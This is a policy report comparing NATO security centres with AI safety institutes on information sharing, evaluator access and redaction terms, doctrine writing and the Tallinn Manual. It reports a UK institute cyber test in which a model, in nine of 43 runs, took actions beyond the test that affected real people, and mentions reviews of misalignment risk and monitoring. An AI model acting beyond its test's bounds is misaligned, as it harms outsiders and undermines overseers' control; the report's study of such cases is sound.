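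### The weakest agreement in the room

Helsinki's rules give a document the strictest protection that any applicable agreement requires. A speaker may tell a meeting only what everyone present may hear, so a single participant without the right agreement or clearance limits what the others can be told.

The 35 participants in Helsinki form 595 pairs of states. Most pairs share an agreement on protecting classified information, because 31 participants are in NATO, 27 are in the EU, and each organisation has such an agreement. But Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta are only in the EU, and eight others, including Britain, Norway and Türkiye, are only in NATO, which leaves 32 pairs with neither agreement in common. Some of these pairs have probably signed bilateral agreements, but Türkiye and Cyprus are very unlikely to have done so, because Türkiye does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus.

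Those 32 pairs make up only about one in twenty of all pairs, but a meeting of all the participants includes every one of them. The weakest agreement therefore largely determines how sensitive the material shared at full meetings can be, though it has much less effect on smaller ones. Two states with a good agreement can talk privately, and the centre can limit a briefing to those allowed to hear it. The centres do not publish how often they do this.

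Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States have shared intelligence for decades, but they account for only six of the 45 pairs among the Network's ten members. Kenya and Singapore belong to neither NATO nor the EU, and the Network's mission statement has no security clause. Unless the members agree on common rules, a full meeting can safely discuss only information that every member could read elsewhere.

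### How the centres keep most of their work unclassified

The security centres mostly deal with these limits by producing work that is not secret. Riga's survey of online manipulation uses public posts. Teams in Tallinn's Locked Shields exercise defend simulated networks, so a country can take part without showing the others how it protects its real ones.

Some material falls into a useful middle category between public and classified: officials do not publish it but can share it without clearances. Allied Command Transformation has an unclassified portal for this material, open to registered users, and NATO bodies use it to send requests to the centres. A headquarters has to send classified requests through a separate, secure channel.

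Centres can also split an event into a conference for members and partners and a closed session for people with clearances. This takes a good deal of extra work, and sometimes the person who knows most about a subject is not in the session where it is discussed.

AI institutes could copy most of this. They could practise joint testing on models that anyone can download and run, which involves no company secrets. An institute could also send its test to another institute that already has access to an unreleased model, and get back a score. The second institute would not have to share the model, but it would see the test, and the developer probably would too.

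The centres can work mainly with open material because their members keep intelligence within their own governments and use the centres for training, law and concepts. An AI institute would find this harder, because its most valuable work is often testing a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

### What companies let evaluators publish

Britain's institute tests unreleased models only with the companies' consent, and companies have reasons to be careful about what they share. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish reasoned conclusions.

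Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and keeps a fuller private version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

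Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. The company redacted nothing. After it commented, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved part of the method, but they did not change their conclusions.

Another section of the same Anthropic report shows that small differences in wording can matter. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version stated that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of the company's research. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought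 the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

METR published a broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In this one, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions more harmful, because other experts cannot check which interpretation is best.

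OpenAI began a similar scheme in November 2026. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), six people from Apollo Research, another evaluation group, will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what they learn from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they can report the refusal.

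| Evaluation | What the company may withhold | What the evaluators may disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | Anything, including the whole review | That Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any information not already public | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether they mattered to the findings |
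| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions, and any refusal to confirm what staff said |

Anthropic offered METR closer access a month before OpenAI's pilot began. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company has given six METR staff access much like an employee's and cannot veto what they publish. It can still demand some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

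The right to publish matters little if evaluators see only a small part of the evidence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot seemed much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised. The dispute has continued into December. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to one part of one model's training, and that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

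Public institutes could adopt the best of these terms. A company should be able to remove trade secrets from a report but not suppress its conclusion, and the institute should always be free to disclose that material was removed and whether it mattered to the conclusion. METR already includes such a statement in its reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Governments could attach the same statement to findings they send one another.

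A joint institute would also have to protect what the companies gave it. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. Later, attackers who may have been the same ones probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An institute holding secrets from several developers would be a more attractive target, and every additional member with a copy would give attackers another way in.

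### A proposal for the Network

Thurnherr (2025) sets out the most detailed scheme for sharing within the Network in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. Thurnherr writes from the point of view of the British and American institutes and sees three main benefits. Shared methods and standards would spare companies from conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to where the rules are weakest. Openness by these two institutes, which are closest to the leading developers, would earn the trust of the others. More institutes could also contribute to the research without needless duplication.

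The two main risks of sharing are that companies would stop cooperating if an institute shared their secrets too widely, and that a leak could help competing states or criminals. Even safety information can help a rival, since test results may point to a promising line of research, and work that makes a model safer often makes it more reliable. Thurnherr also mentions that sharing takes time, that every institute may adopt the same methods and the same mistakes, and that a plan is hard to change once others have adopted it.

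Under the scheme, officials check whether information that seems useful to share is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If neither is true, the information goes to the whole Network by default. If either is true, officials withhold it from the Network, though they might still share it with a trusted ally. They decide unclear cases one by one.

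| Thurnherr's category | What it contains |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Early research results; detailed test methods; forecasts of capabilities and risks; test results, once the company has released the model |
| "High Trust": withhold from the Network for now | Test results before release; access to unreleased models; companies' proprietary information, such as model weights; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

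This is a sensible starting point, and the Network has since published common guidance on testing, which belongs in Thurnherr's first category. But the categories mostly sort information by type, and its content may matter more. Leaking a result that shows an unreleased model is poor at chemistry would do little harm, while leaking a detailed method for getting a released model to plan a cyber attack could do a lot. Thurnherr accepts that the categories need finer divisions.

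The scheme also puts test results in the most restricted category before a model's release, when a warning would be most useful. Even if one trusted ally receives the results, Kenya or Singapore might learn of a danger only once people there could use the model. The restriction helps protect the companies' cooperation, which Thurnherr notes would matter less if the institutes could compel companies to provide information, as the EU's AI Office already can.

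### An invented case: a dangerous finding before release

Suppose a national institute is testing a model that its developer plans to release in three weeks. The testers find that the model can discover and exploit unknown flaws in common software far better than anything already on sale. The institute has access by contract, and the developer has the final say on release. The timetable below is a suggested way to handle such a case under a tiered scheme.

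| When | Who | What they learn | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | The developer's named safety and security contacts | The full results and test records | The secure channel in the access contract |
| Within a day | The institute's own government, including its cyber security agency | The results and an estimate of how serious they are | The national classified network |
| Within three days | One or two foreign institutes able to repeat the test | The method and results; access to the model if the developer agrees | Bilateral agreement |
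| Within a week | Every member of the Network | A one-page warning, without the method | Restricted but unclassified portal |
| On release | The public | A summary, the safeguards in place, and whether the institute has withheld important evidence | The institute's website |
| Once safeguards have worked for some months | Members that test models; later perhaps the public | The test method | The portal, or publication |

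The institute should tell the developer first because only the developer can delay the release or add safeguards. The developer may also be able to explain a false alarm, such as when testers accidentally gave the model the answers. The institute should not wait for that conversation to finish before telling its own government, since companies can take weeks to agree on what a result means.

Other governments should be told next, in two stages. The first should include only the few foreign institutes that will repeat the test, since they need nearly all the details. The second should give the other members only what they need to act: the kind of risk, its likely severity, the expected release date and the time of the next update. Kenya's institute, for example, could use this information to alert the national cyber agency and ask ministries to apply software updates quickly. It would not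 need the method for either step, and every extra copy would increase the risk of a leak.

The consent rule would be the hardest to negotiate. If the institute applied originator control to everything it learned from the developer, the developer could stop any warning from leaving the country. The distinction between background and foreground in the Riga texts offers a solution. The model and everything the developer discloses about it would be background, which the developer controls. The institute's judgement of severity would be foreground, and the institute could send it to other governments after giving the developer, say, 48 hours to correct mistakes and mark trade secrets.

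In countries where testing is voluntary, a developer could refuse to sign such a contract, or could sign it and then offer less access. The exception should therefore apply only to abilities that could cause severe harm on a large scale. Companies would probably also want to know what other governments may do with the information. The European Commission sits in the Network and can also fine AI companies, so a British warning could lead to an enforcement case. NATO allies may use one another's secrets only for the alliance's purposes, and the Network could adopt a similar rule limiting warnings to protective uses. The Commission might find it hard to promise this, since it could not easily ignore evidence that a company had broken EU law.

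The warning could leave out the company's name, but so few developers can build the most advanced models that many readers would guess it. If the company is publicly traded, the finding could also affect its share price. The institute should keep a list of everyone who receives the warning, and recipients should promise not to trade on it.

Over-classification is another danger. If the institute's government marked the whole finding secret on the first day, members without a security agreement could receive nothing until officials had reviewed it again. Intelligence agencies often handle this by writing a version of a report for a wider audience and putting the sensitive detail in a separate part. The institute should write its one-page warning the same way, before anyone decides how to classify the rest.

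Some cases would need a faster timetable. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back, and other people can remove the model's safeguards. If such a release were only two days away, all the members would need the warning before the second institute had repeated the test, and the warning should state that the result is unconfirmed.

People outside governments and AI developers may also need to know about sensitive findings. In 2026 Britain's institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting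 incident* (2026). The institute published a report on 4 August. Anthropic's own analysis came out 80 days later, on 23 October, alongside an independent report.

That case concerned a model's behaviour during a test rather than a warning before release, but it shows that the tiered scheme makes no provision for outsiders harmed by a test. The institute should tell them directly, within a day or so, what happened to their systems, without requiring a security clearance. In the invented case, the makers of the vulnerable software belong in the same group. They need the details of each flaw well before the model's release, because until they fix it, anyone else who finds it could use it against their customers.

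## Writing official doctrine and standards

Governments can ignore most of what the security centres write. The main exception is NATO doctrine, which states formally agree to use. The centres are custodians of 42 allied publications, so a few experts in one office may be drafting principles that armed forces across the alliance will follow. AI institutes also write guidance, but most of it is not backed by a similar agreement between states to use it.

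### How the allies agree a text

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine Development* (2019) divides doctrine into three levels. The first contains broad publications on subjects such as intelligence, operations and planning, the second covers particular functions such as land operations or civil-military cooperation, and the third contains tactics and procedures. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, the centres contribute significantly to the third level.

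A working group of national delegates and NATO staff manages the first two levels of doctrine, with help from specialist groups on subjects such as medicine. A standardisation board of the allies' representatives sits above the working group and approves each project.

A revision starts with a questionnaire in which Allied Command Transformation asks states, NATO headquarters and centres what is wrong with the existing text. A workshop then goes through the answers. If the text needs a full revision, the command drafts a "doctrine task", which names the custodian and sets the title, scope, outline and timetable. Once the board has approved the task, the custodian forms a writing team from volunteers.

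Each ally sends one coordinated set of comments on a draft and marks each comment as critical, substantive or editorial. An ally uses a critical comment to warn that it may refuse to ratify the text or may opt out of part of it. Every comment must include replacement wording, which discourages vague complaints. The custodian then holds a meeting to settle the comments by consensus and records a reason for each rejection. The working group and the board must settle any critical comments that remain.

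The table shows the time limits for a revision with two rounds of comment.

| Stage | Who does the work | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, workshop and doctrine task | Allied Command Transformation, the working group and the board | About 210 days |
| First draft | Custodian and writing team | 180 days |
| First round of comments | Allies, NATO headquarters and centres | 90 days |
| Settling comments; second draft | Custodian and writing team | 120 days |
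| Second round of comments | Allies, NATO headquarters and centres | 90 days |
| Settling comments; third draft | Custodian and writing team | 90 days |
| Check against other doctrine; corrections | Allies and other custodians, then the custodian | 60 days |
| Approval and ratification | The board, then the allies | 134 days |
| Publication | NATO's standardisation office | 30 days |

These limits add up to 1,004 days, or about two years and nine months. Wholly new doctrine gets another 60 days for ratification, and the board can grant extensions.

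Allies ratify a text by replying to a standardisation agreement (STANAG), in which states undertake to apply a standard in whole or in part. NATO (2022) lists six possible replies. An ally can ratify the text and apply it now or later, in either case with or without reservations. It can also decline to ratify, or decline to take part. In a reservation, the ally names the parts it does not intend to apply fully or at all. NATO publishes the text once enough allies have ratified it and nobody has objected during a final period of ten working days.

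Publishing a NATO text does not by itself change what an army does. Each ally still has to put the text into its own doctrine, courses and exercises, and report its progress to NATO. Britain normally adopts the NATO text as its own, adding British passages where its approach differs. It writes a separate publication only if it cannot use NATO's or none exists. The United States also helps write allied doctrine, but its Joint Chiefs of Staff maintain a separate system of American doctrine.

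### What a custodian controls

The custodian helps to prepare the questionnaire and the task, recruits the writing team, chairs its meetings and produces every draft. It can set aside comments that don't propose replacement wording, and it can make small corrections later without another ratification. It also benefits from writing first, because the allies mostly comment on the text in front of them.

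But the custodian cannot choose the subject, widen the scope or extend the deadline on its own authority. If a draft departs substantially from its task without approval, the board will not send it for ratification. The custodian must also follow NATO policy, higher-level doctrine and the alliance's agreed vocabulary. The role gives it no vote on the result.

A custodian also has no power over what armies do with the text. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, similarly argues that the allies, rather than NATO's own structures, hold the crucial means of carrying out NATO's policy on protecting civilians.

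### One doctrine, from task to use

The doctrine AJP-3.19 covers civil-military cooperation (CIMIC), which is how armed forces deal with local authorities, aid organisations and the surrounding population. The CIMIC centre in The Hague is its custodian.

The previous text, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Civil-Military Cooperation*, was dated 8 February 2013. In 2016 the allies decided on a full revision, and the centre led the writing team, according to the CIMIC Centre of Excellence's *Allied Joint Publication for civil-military cooperation handed over to the Director CCOE*. NATO published the new doctrine on 9 November 2018. The revision therefore took 22 to 34 months, depending on when in 2016 it began, which is roughly what the time limits allow.

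Britain published *Allied Joint Doctrine for Civil-Military Cooperation (AJP-3.19)* (2018) on its government website on 19 November, ten days after NATO did. By the end of the month, three staff members from the CIMIC Centre of Excellence had gone to Budapest to teach the doctrine to Hungarian personnel, on the first of what the centre called its "roadshows".

The centre also led the next revision. The CIMIC Centre of Excellence's *Fourth Writing Team* lists the participants in one drafting meeting as staff from four NATO headquarters, two multinational CIMIC units, the stability policing centre in Vicenza and a US Army school. Only the school was a purely national body, so most governments gave their views through written comments. NATO published the second edition on 13 June 2025, and Britain published it on 25 June.

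It is hard to tell how much of the centre's wording survived, because drafts and comments circulate on a NATO forum that requires an account and the published text does not credit individual passages. In 2020 the centre introduced its own method for analysing the "civil factors" that affect an operation. Five years later, the new edition dropped the old list of core functions and made "civil factor integration" one of two core activities. The centre's thinking probably shaped that change, though other members of the team may have had the same ideas.

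The states' objections are easier to see because NATO prints reservations at the front of its doctrine publications. The 2018 edition of *Allied Joint Doctrine for Civil-Military Cooperation* records none, and the 2025 edition records reservations from Canada and Italy.

Canada's reservations are about what its forces can do. Canadian CIMIC staff are not yet part of the country's emergency management offices, so they do not report on civilian resilience as the doctrine expects. Canada also trains CIMIC generalists, and supplying specialists with medical, engineering or agricultural backgrounds would take substantial effort.

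Italy objects to the text because, in its view, an annex wrongly treats gendarmerie-type forces as military police and leaves contact with local police to staff under the provost marshal, the senior military police adviser. Italy wants personnel engaged in stability policing to do this work. The Vicenza centre, which Italy hosts, was on the writing team, but its involvement did not guarantee that the host government would accept the result.

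The most surprising criticism came from the doctrine's custodian. A year after publication, the branch of the CIMIC Centre of Excellence that had led the drafting published *Preliminary Findings AJP 3.19* (2026). *Preliminary Findings* identifies two main faults in the doctrine's account of multi-domain operations, NATO's approach to combining action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. First, the doctrine confuses this military approach with the wider coordination of diplomacy, economic policy and force, which is the responsibility of governments. Second, it describes the role of CIMIC one domain at a time, although the approach is meant to work across domains.

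Perhaps the centre lost these arguments during drafting, had to follow higher-level doctrine, or changed its mind afterwards. The public record does not show which. The centre was still free to criticise an official text it had helped to write, and its criticism can feed into the next edition. An AI institute that drafts a common standard should keep the same freedom.

Whether armies applied the doctrine is even less clear. The Canadian reservations describe two gaps in one country. For the other allies, the printed doctrine shows which ones objected but not which ones changed their training. The CIMIC Centre of Excellence has had a similar problem with its own analysis method. Six years after introducing it, the centre reported in *NATO CIMIC Analysis and Assessment Capability* (2026) that there had been little systematic evidence of how the method performed in practice, and it has now used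 surveys, interviews and observation to find out.

### Why states adopt a centre's draft

Part of the explanation is that a procedure for adopting the text already existed. The allies adopted the 2025 edition under STANAG 2509, the agreement that had also covered the 2013 edition, so the centre did not have to persuade anyone to create a new procedure.

The allies had also asked for the doctrine and approved its subject and scope before the centre started writing, so no ministry could reasonably complain that outsiders had intruded on its policy. The headquarters and units that would use the doctrine then helped to write it, and each government could correct drafts during rounds of comment before having to accept or reject the final version.

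Finally, the allies have to reply to a request for ratification by a deadline, whereas a defence ministry might never read a report from The Hague. This duty is weak, since an ally can reply that it is not participating, and NATO can publish without waiting for every ally. Still, somebody in each ministry has to read the draft and take a position.

The CIMIC Centre of Excellence also produces work without these conditions. Its *CIMIC Handbook 2026* (2026) is expressly not a NATO publication, so the centre can revise it at any time, but no army has agreed to follow it.

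### Which bodies could do this for AI

The most established route is through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), private bodies with a joint committee on AI. Each country has one seat in ISO, usually held by its national standards body. The American seat belongs to a private organisation, the American National Standards Institute, even though the American AI centre is part of the government's standards agency. An AI institute can therefore advise its country's delegation or put forward an expert for a technical group, but does not decide how the country votes.

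Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, found that the institutes had played little part in the committee's work. By then the committee had published 31 AI standards and was developing 35 more. According to Fort, its members mostly lacked deep expertise in AI and relied on advice from their national industries, which gave companies a chance to influence the standards. Institutes could offer more independent advice.

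Fort proposed three models for the institutes:

| Model | Who takes part | Strength | Weakness | Suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded states | Ten states and the EU, all signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | Fast and expert | Less legitimate elsewhere, especially in China | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China | Both countries, perhaps with the other signatories | Expert, and could build trust | Depends on strong political backing | Plans for responding to incidents |
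| Global | The existing ISO/IEC committee | Broad participation | Slow, with less AI expertise | Common terms; shared methods for interpreting models |

Fort thought the three could run side by side, with the institutes taking part in each to keep them consistent. The Network has since come to resemble the group of like-minded states most closely, although it includes Kenya and lacks Germany and Italy. Its July 2026 guidance does not address how much risk is acceptable, so the thresholds Fort had in mind for this group are still missing. Fort also warned that most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff to write standards.

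The EU has the procedure most like NATO's. Article 56 of its AI Act required the AI Office to organise codes of practice for the makers of general-purpose models, listed subjects to cover and set a deadline of 2 May 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and around 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment. The code appeared on 10 July 2025, about nine months after work began and ten weeks late.

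Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't has to show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Office ran the process while outside experts wrote the text, so its role is more like Allied Command Transformation's than a custodian's.

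National AI safety institutes mostly publish voluntary guidance. The American institute issued a draft guide on managing the misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. No regulator has a rule that could draw on the British institute's methods, though a government department could require them in its own contracts for AI systems.

| | NATO doctrine | EU code of practice | The Network's guidance |
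|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure waiting for the text | Standing agreements and regular reviews | The AI Act | None |
| Who asked for it | The allies | The EU's legislators | The members themselves |
| Who wrote it | A custodian, with a volunteer team | Independent experts | The members' institutes |
| Who has to answer | Every ally, by a deadline | Developers must comply with the Act, but need not sign | Nobody |

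The Network could fill its last gap without a treaty or a common budget. Each member could promise to reply within 90 days to any guidance the Network publishes, stating whether its own institute will use it now, later, with named exceptions or not at all. If the replies were public, a developer whose model was being tested in both Japan and Britain could see in advance where the methods would differ, much as an officer can learn from Canada's reservations what to expect from Canadian staff.

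A reply of this kind would bind only the institutes. NATO doctrine works through governments that command their own armies. Because AI companies are not under government command, a government would still need a law, a contract or the company's consent to turn guidance into a rule for developers.

### Guidance that keeps pace with the models

An ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop, and Fort notes that committees typically revise one every five years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. At that rate, it would release about eleven versions in the time NATO takes to revise one publication.

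The EU's code took nine months, long enough for about three such versions. The Network's guidance came seven months after the San Diego meeting. Both took much less time than a formal standard does, but either could be out of date on some points when published.

Some parts of a standard go out of date much more slowly than others. Rules on keeping test records, reporting results and declaring conflicts of interest would probably suit next year's models as well as this year's, but a list of test questions or a score that counts as dangerous might not. NATO keeps principles and procedures in separate publications. AI bodies could do the same, putting the slow-changing rules in formal standards and covering the tests in short guides.

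NATO's two strategic commands can issue a "joint operational guideline" when forces need immediate guidance and formal doctrine is not ready. A guideline is not approved doctrine, and the command cancels it once formal doctrine includes its content or the need has passed. The Military Committee can also authorise a fast track for doctrine, with a shorter timetable and special conditions for ratification.

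Interim guidance of this kind would suit AI testing well, and the Network's document already resembles it. However, fewer people check an interim text, so mistakes are more likely to get through. Interim guidance can also stay in place for years. Under the AI Act, the makers of the most capable models can rely on the code of practice until a formal European standard replaces it, but the date is uncertain. The European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline for separate AI standards on high-risk systems.

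The Network could withdraw each guide after 12 months unless the members renewed it, and name one institute to correct it in the meantime. It should also remove old versions from circulation, so that a company cannot pick whichever version its model passed. NATO does this by telling holders to destroy superseded editions.

If a law requires developers to follow such a guide, it would be safer to name a particular edition and let a minister adopt each new one after, say, 30 days for objections. Requiring "the latest version" would keep the law current, but it would also let a few technical staff, some employed by other governments, change companies' legal duties without a vote.

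## Influencing states without official authority

The Tallinn Manual, the best-known work from any centre, never went through the ratification that gives NATO doctrine its standing. Foreign ministries argue about its rules even though no state has approved them.

### How the experts wrote the Tallinn Manual

In 2009, two years after the cyber attacks on Estonia, the Tallinn centre started a project on how existing international law applies to cyber attacks between states. No treaty specifically covered them, and governments had said little about which rules they thought applied. The centre invited independent lawyers to restate the law as they understood it, in numbered rules with a commentary on each. The 2013 edition covers operations severe enough to count as a use of force or to form part of a war. The 2017 edition adds the far more common incidents below that level.

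Nineteen experts wrote the 2017 edition, according to CCDCOE's page about the book, *Tallinn Manual*. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College and the University of Exeter, directed the project, with support from the centre's lawyers and computer specialists. The manual presents the experts' own views, which neither NATO nor the centre nor any sponsoring nation endorses, so a government can reject a rule without opposing its allies.

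The Tallinn Manual includes a rule only if all of its experts accepted it. The 2013 edition has 95 rules and the 2017 edition has 154. Where the experts agreed on a rule but not on how far it reaches, the commentary gives the competing views. Rule 4 of the 2017 edition, for example, forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. Most of the experts thought that causing physical damage on foreign territory was enough to break this rule, but the experts could not agree about operations that damage nothing and leave systems working.

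The Tallinn experts handled dissent better than the centres' steering committees do, where one objection can stop a project. An expert's objection could keep a sentence out of the rules, but the argument still appeared in the Tallinn Manual, where a government lawyer could find and use it.

The experts also consulted governments for the 2017 edition. Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0* describes a meeting in the Netherlands in April 2015 with legal advisers from more than 35 states. According to the centre's own history, legal advisers from nearly 50 states took part in the process as a whole. The officials could comment on drafts but had no vote, so they could correct the text without committing their governments to it. State legal advisers were also the main intended audience, according to Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*.

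The centre began work on a third edition in 2021 and planned to take five years. CCDCOE used an online tool to invite experts worldwide to suggest changes that reflected what states had done since 2017. Outside scholars have written some of the new material, including a contribution on settling disputes peacefully, which the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice announced in *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (June 2025). The five years are now up, but Just Security's *Marko Milanovic*, a profile of one of the two general editors, still describes the project as ongoing.

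### What states did with it

Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, looked for evidence that states had accepted the Tallinn Manual's rules by studying how states behaved in eleven cyber operations that took place after the 2013 edition came out. They concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules, and that states differed in how much they wanted legal certainty.

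The American government blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and imposed sanctions, but President Barack Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism", a phrase with no meaning in international law. By avoiding legal terms, the government kept its choice of responses open and set no standard that others could later apply to American operations.

Eleven is a small number of cases, and a study of public conduct cannot detect a legal adviser's use of the manual in a confidential memo. *Lex Lata Comes with a Date*, Boer's reply to the study, also questions whether the manual contains rules for states to accept or reject. The experts behind the 2013 edition tried to state the law as it stood in June 2012. Much of international law changes with what states do, so if a state acted against a rule in 2016, its conduct alone would rarely show whether it was breaking the rule, rejecting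 it or helping to change it.

Mačák replied more favourably in *On the Shelf, But Close at Hand*, arguing that work by people outside government is critical to developing this law. Efrony and Shany themselves thought states might warm to the rules as they came to need coordinated responses to attacks.

States did become more willing to say how they thought international law applied to cyber operations. Estonia, the Netherlands and France published official statements in 2019, and by November 2022, 25 states had done so, including Brazil, China, Iran, Kenya and Singapore. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports a count from early 2026 by Agnes Kasper, who heads the Tallinn centre's law branch, and a former colleague, Karine Veersalu. They found that 17 NATO allies had published their own positions and that a joint EU declaration of November 2024 covered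 ten more. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Türkiye had published nothing.

Governments have accepted some of the manual's conclusions and rejected others.

| Question | The experts' answer | States that broadly agree | States that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a cyber operation break the law simply by violating sovereignty? | Yes | Most NATO allies with a position, including France, Germany and the Netherlands; also Iran | Britain says no; the United States leans the same way |
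| Must an operation be able to force a government's hand to count as unlawful intervention? | Yes | The Netherlands | Australia and New Zealand would also count subtler pressure |
| Must a state act against harmful operations that it knows are coming from its territory? | Yes | Most NATO allies | Britain and the United States say this is not yet a binding duty |

Some of this agreement would have existed without the manual, because the experts and the governments read the same treaties and court judgments. The best evidence of the manual's influence is how governments have treated sovereignty. Before 2017 hardly anyone had described it as a separate rule that a cyber operation could break. Since then several governments have adopted the idea, sometimes in the experts' own words. Britain rejected it, but that also shows influence, because British lawyers had to take a public position on a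 question the experts had raised.

The experts could not control who used their work. Russia and China have long argued for strict sovereignty online, partly to fend off criticism of their censorship, and a broad rule on sovereignty helps them make that case.

The manual's effect on what states do is much harder to find. No government is publicly known to have cancelled or redesigned a cyber operation because of it, though secrecy could hide such a case. Britain and the United States, which both acknowledge conducting offensive cyber operations, are the allies most reluctant to accept rules that would restrict them. Mačák notes that in 2018 US Cyber Command targeted individual Russian hackers to deter them from interfering in the American midterm elections. The manual has given governments a shared vocabulary for arguing about such operations, but there is little sign that it determines whether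 they carry them out.

States can also praise the manuals without accepting their rules. In a 2019 statement quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Applicability of international law*, Estonia, which hosts the centre, credited the manuals with having "vastly developed academic understanding" of the law. This praises the scholarship but does not promise to follow the rules.

The centre now also helps governments write their own positions. CCDCOE's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*, published in May 2025, draws on meetings with 46 states in Addis Ababa, Singapore and Washington. The foreign ministries of Estonia and Japan and the University of Exeter helped produce it. The centre also helps run the Cyber Law Toolkit, a website that applies the law to more than 30 invented incidents and collects states' published positions. NATO Allied Command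 Transformation's *How NATO-accredited Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence Advances Legal Interoperability* (2025) claims that member states "routinely" refer to the centre's legal resources, but gives no example of a decision that changed as a result.

### Locked Shields

The Tallinn centre's yearly exercise influences officials by making them practise. Four countries took part in the first one, in 2010. The 2026 exercise drew more than 4,000 people from 41 countries, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). Sixteen teams, many of them multinational, each had two days to defend a simulated country against about 8,000 attacks.

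The targets in Locked Shields included power grids, 5G networks and satellite systems, and in 2026 the organisers added an election system. CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) explains that teams must also handle legal questions, the press, forensics and national decisions. The centre's legal research feeds into the legal part of the exercise, so officers who would never read a book of 154 rules still have to decide under pressure whether an attack violates sovereignty.

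Participants have mostly described what they changed after returning home only in general terms. The Romanian Ministry of National Defence (2026) wrote that taking part reconfirmed its commitment to building up its cyber defences. *Locked Shields 2026* (Szöllősy, 2026) reports that a Hungarian and South Korean team came ninth and learned valuable lessons. Members of a German and Dutch team that came tenth in 2015 wrote in Militaire Spectator, a Dutch military journal, that they expected the growing attention to industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery and utilities, to lead to better protection for them. These benefits are plausible, but defence ministries have good reason to speak well of an exercise they have paid to join.

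The evidence from South Korea is firmer. It first took part in 2021, and The Asia Business Daily's *NIS to Join NATO's Largest-Ever Cyber Defense Exercise for Fifth Consecutive Year* (2025) reports that it planned to send about 170 experts from 47 organisations in 2025, in a joint team with Canada. By then it had also started its own international exercise, APEX. The Korea Times (2024) reports that defence personnel from more than 20 countries spent three days in Seoul in 2024 practising how to respond to a regional cyber war.

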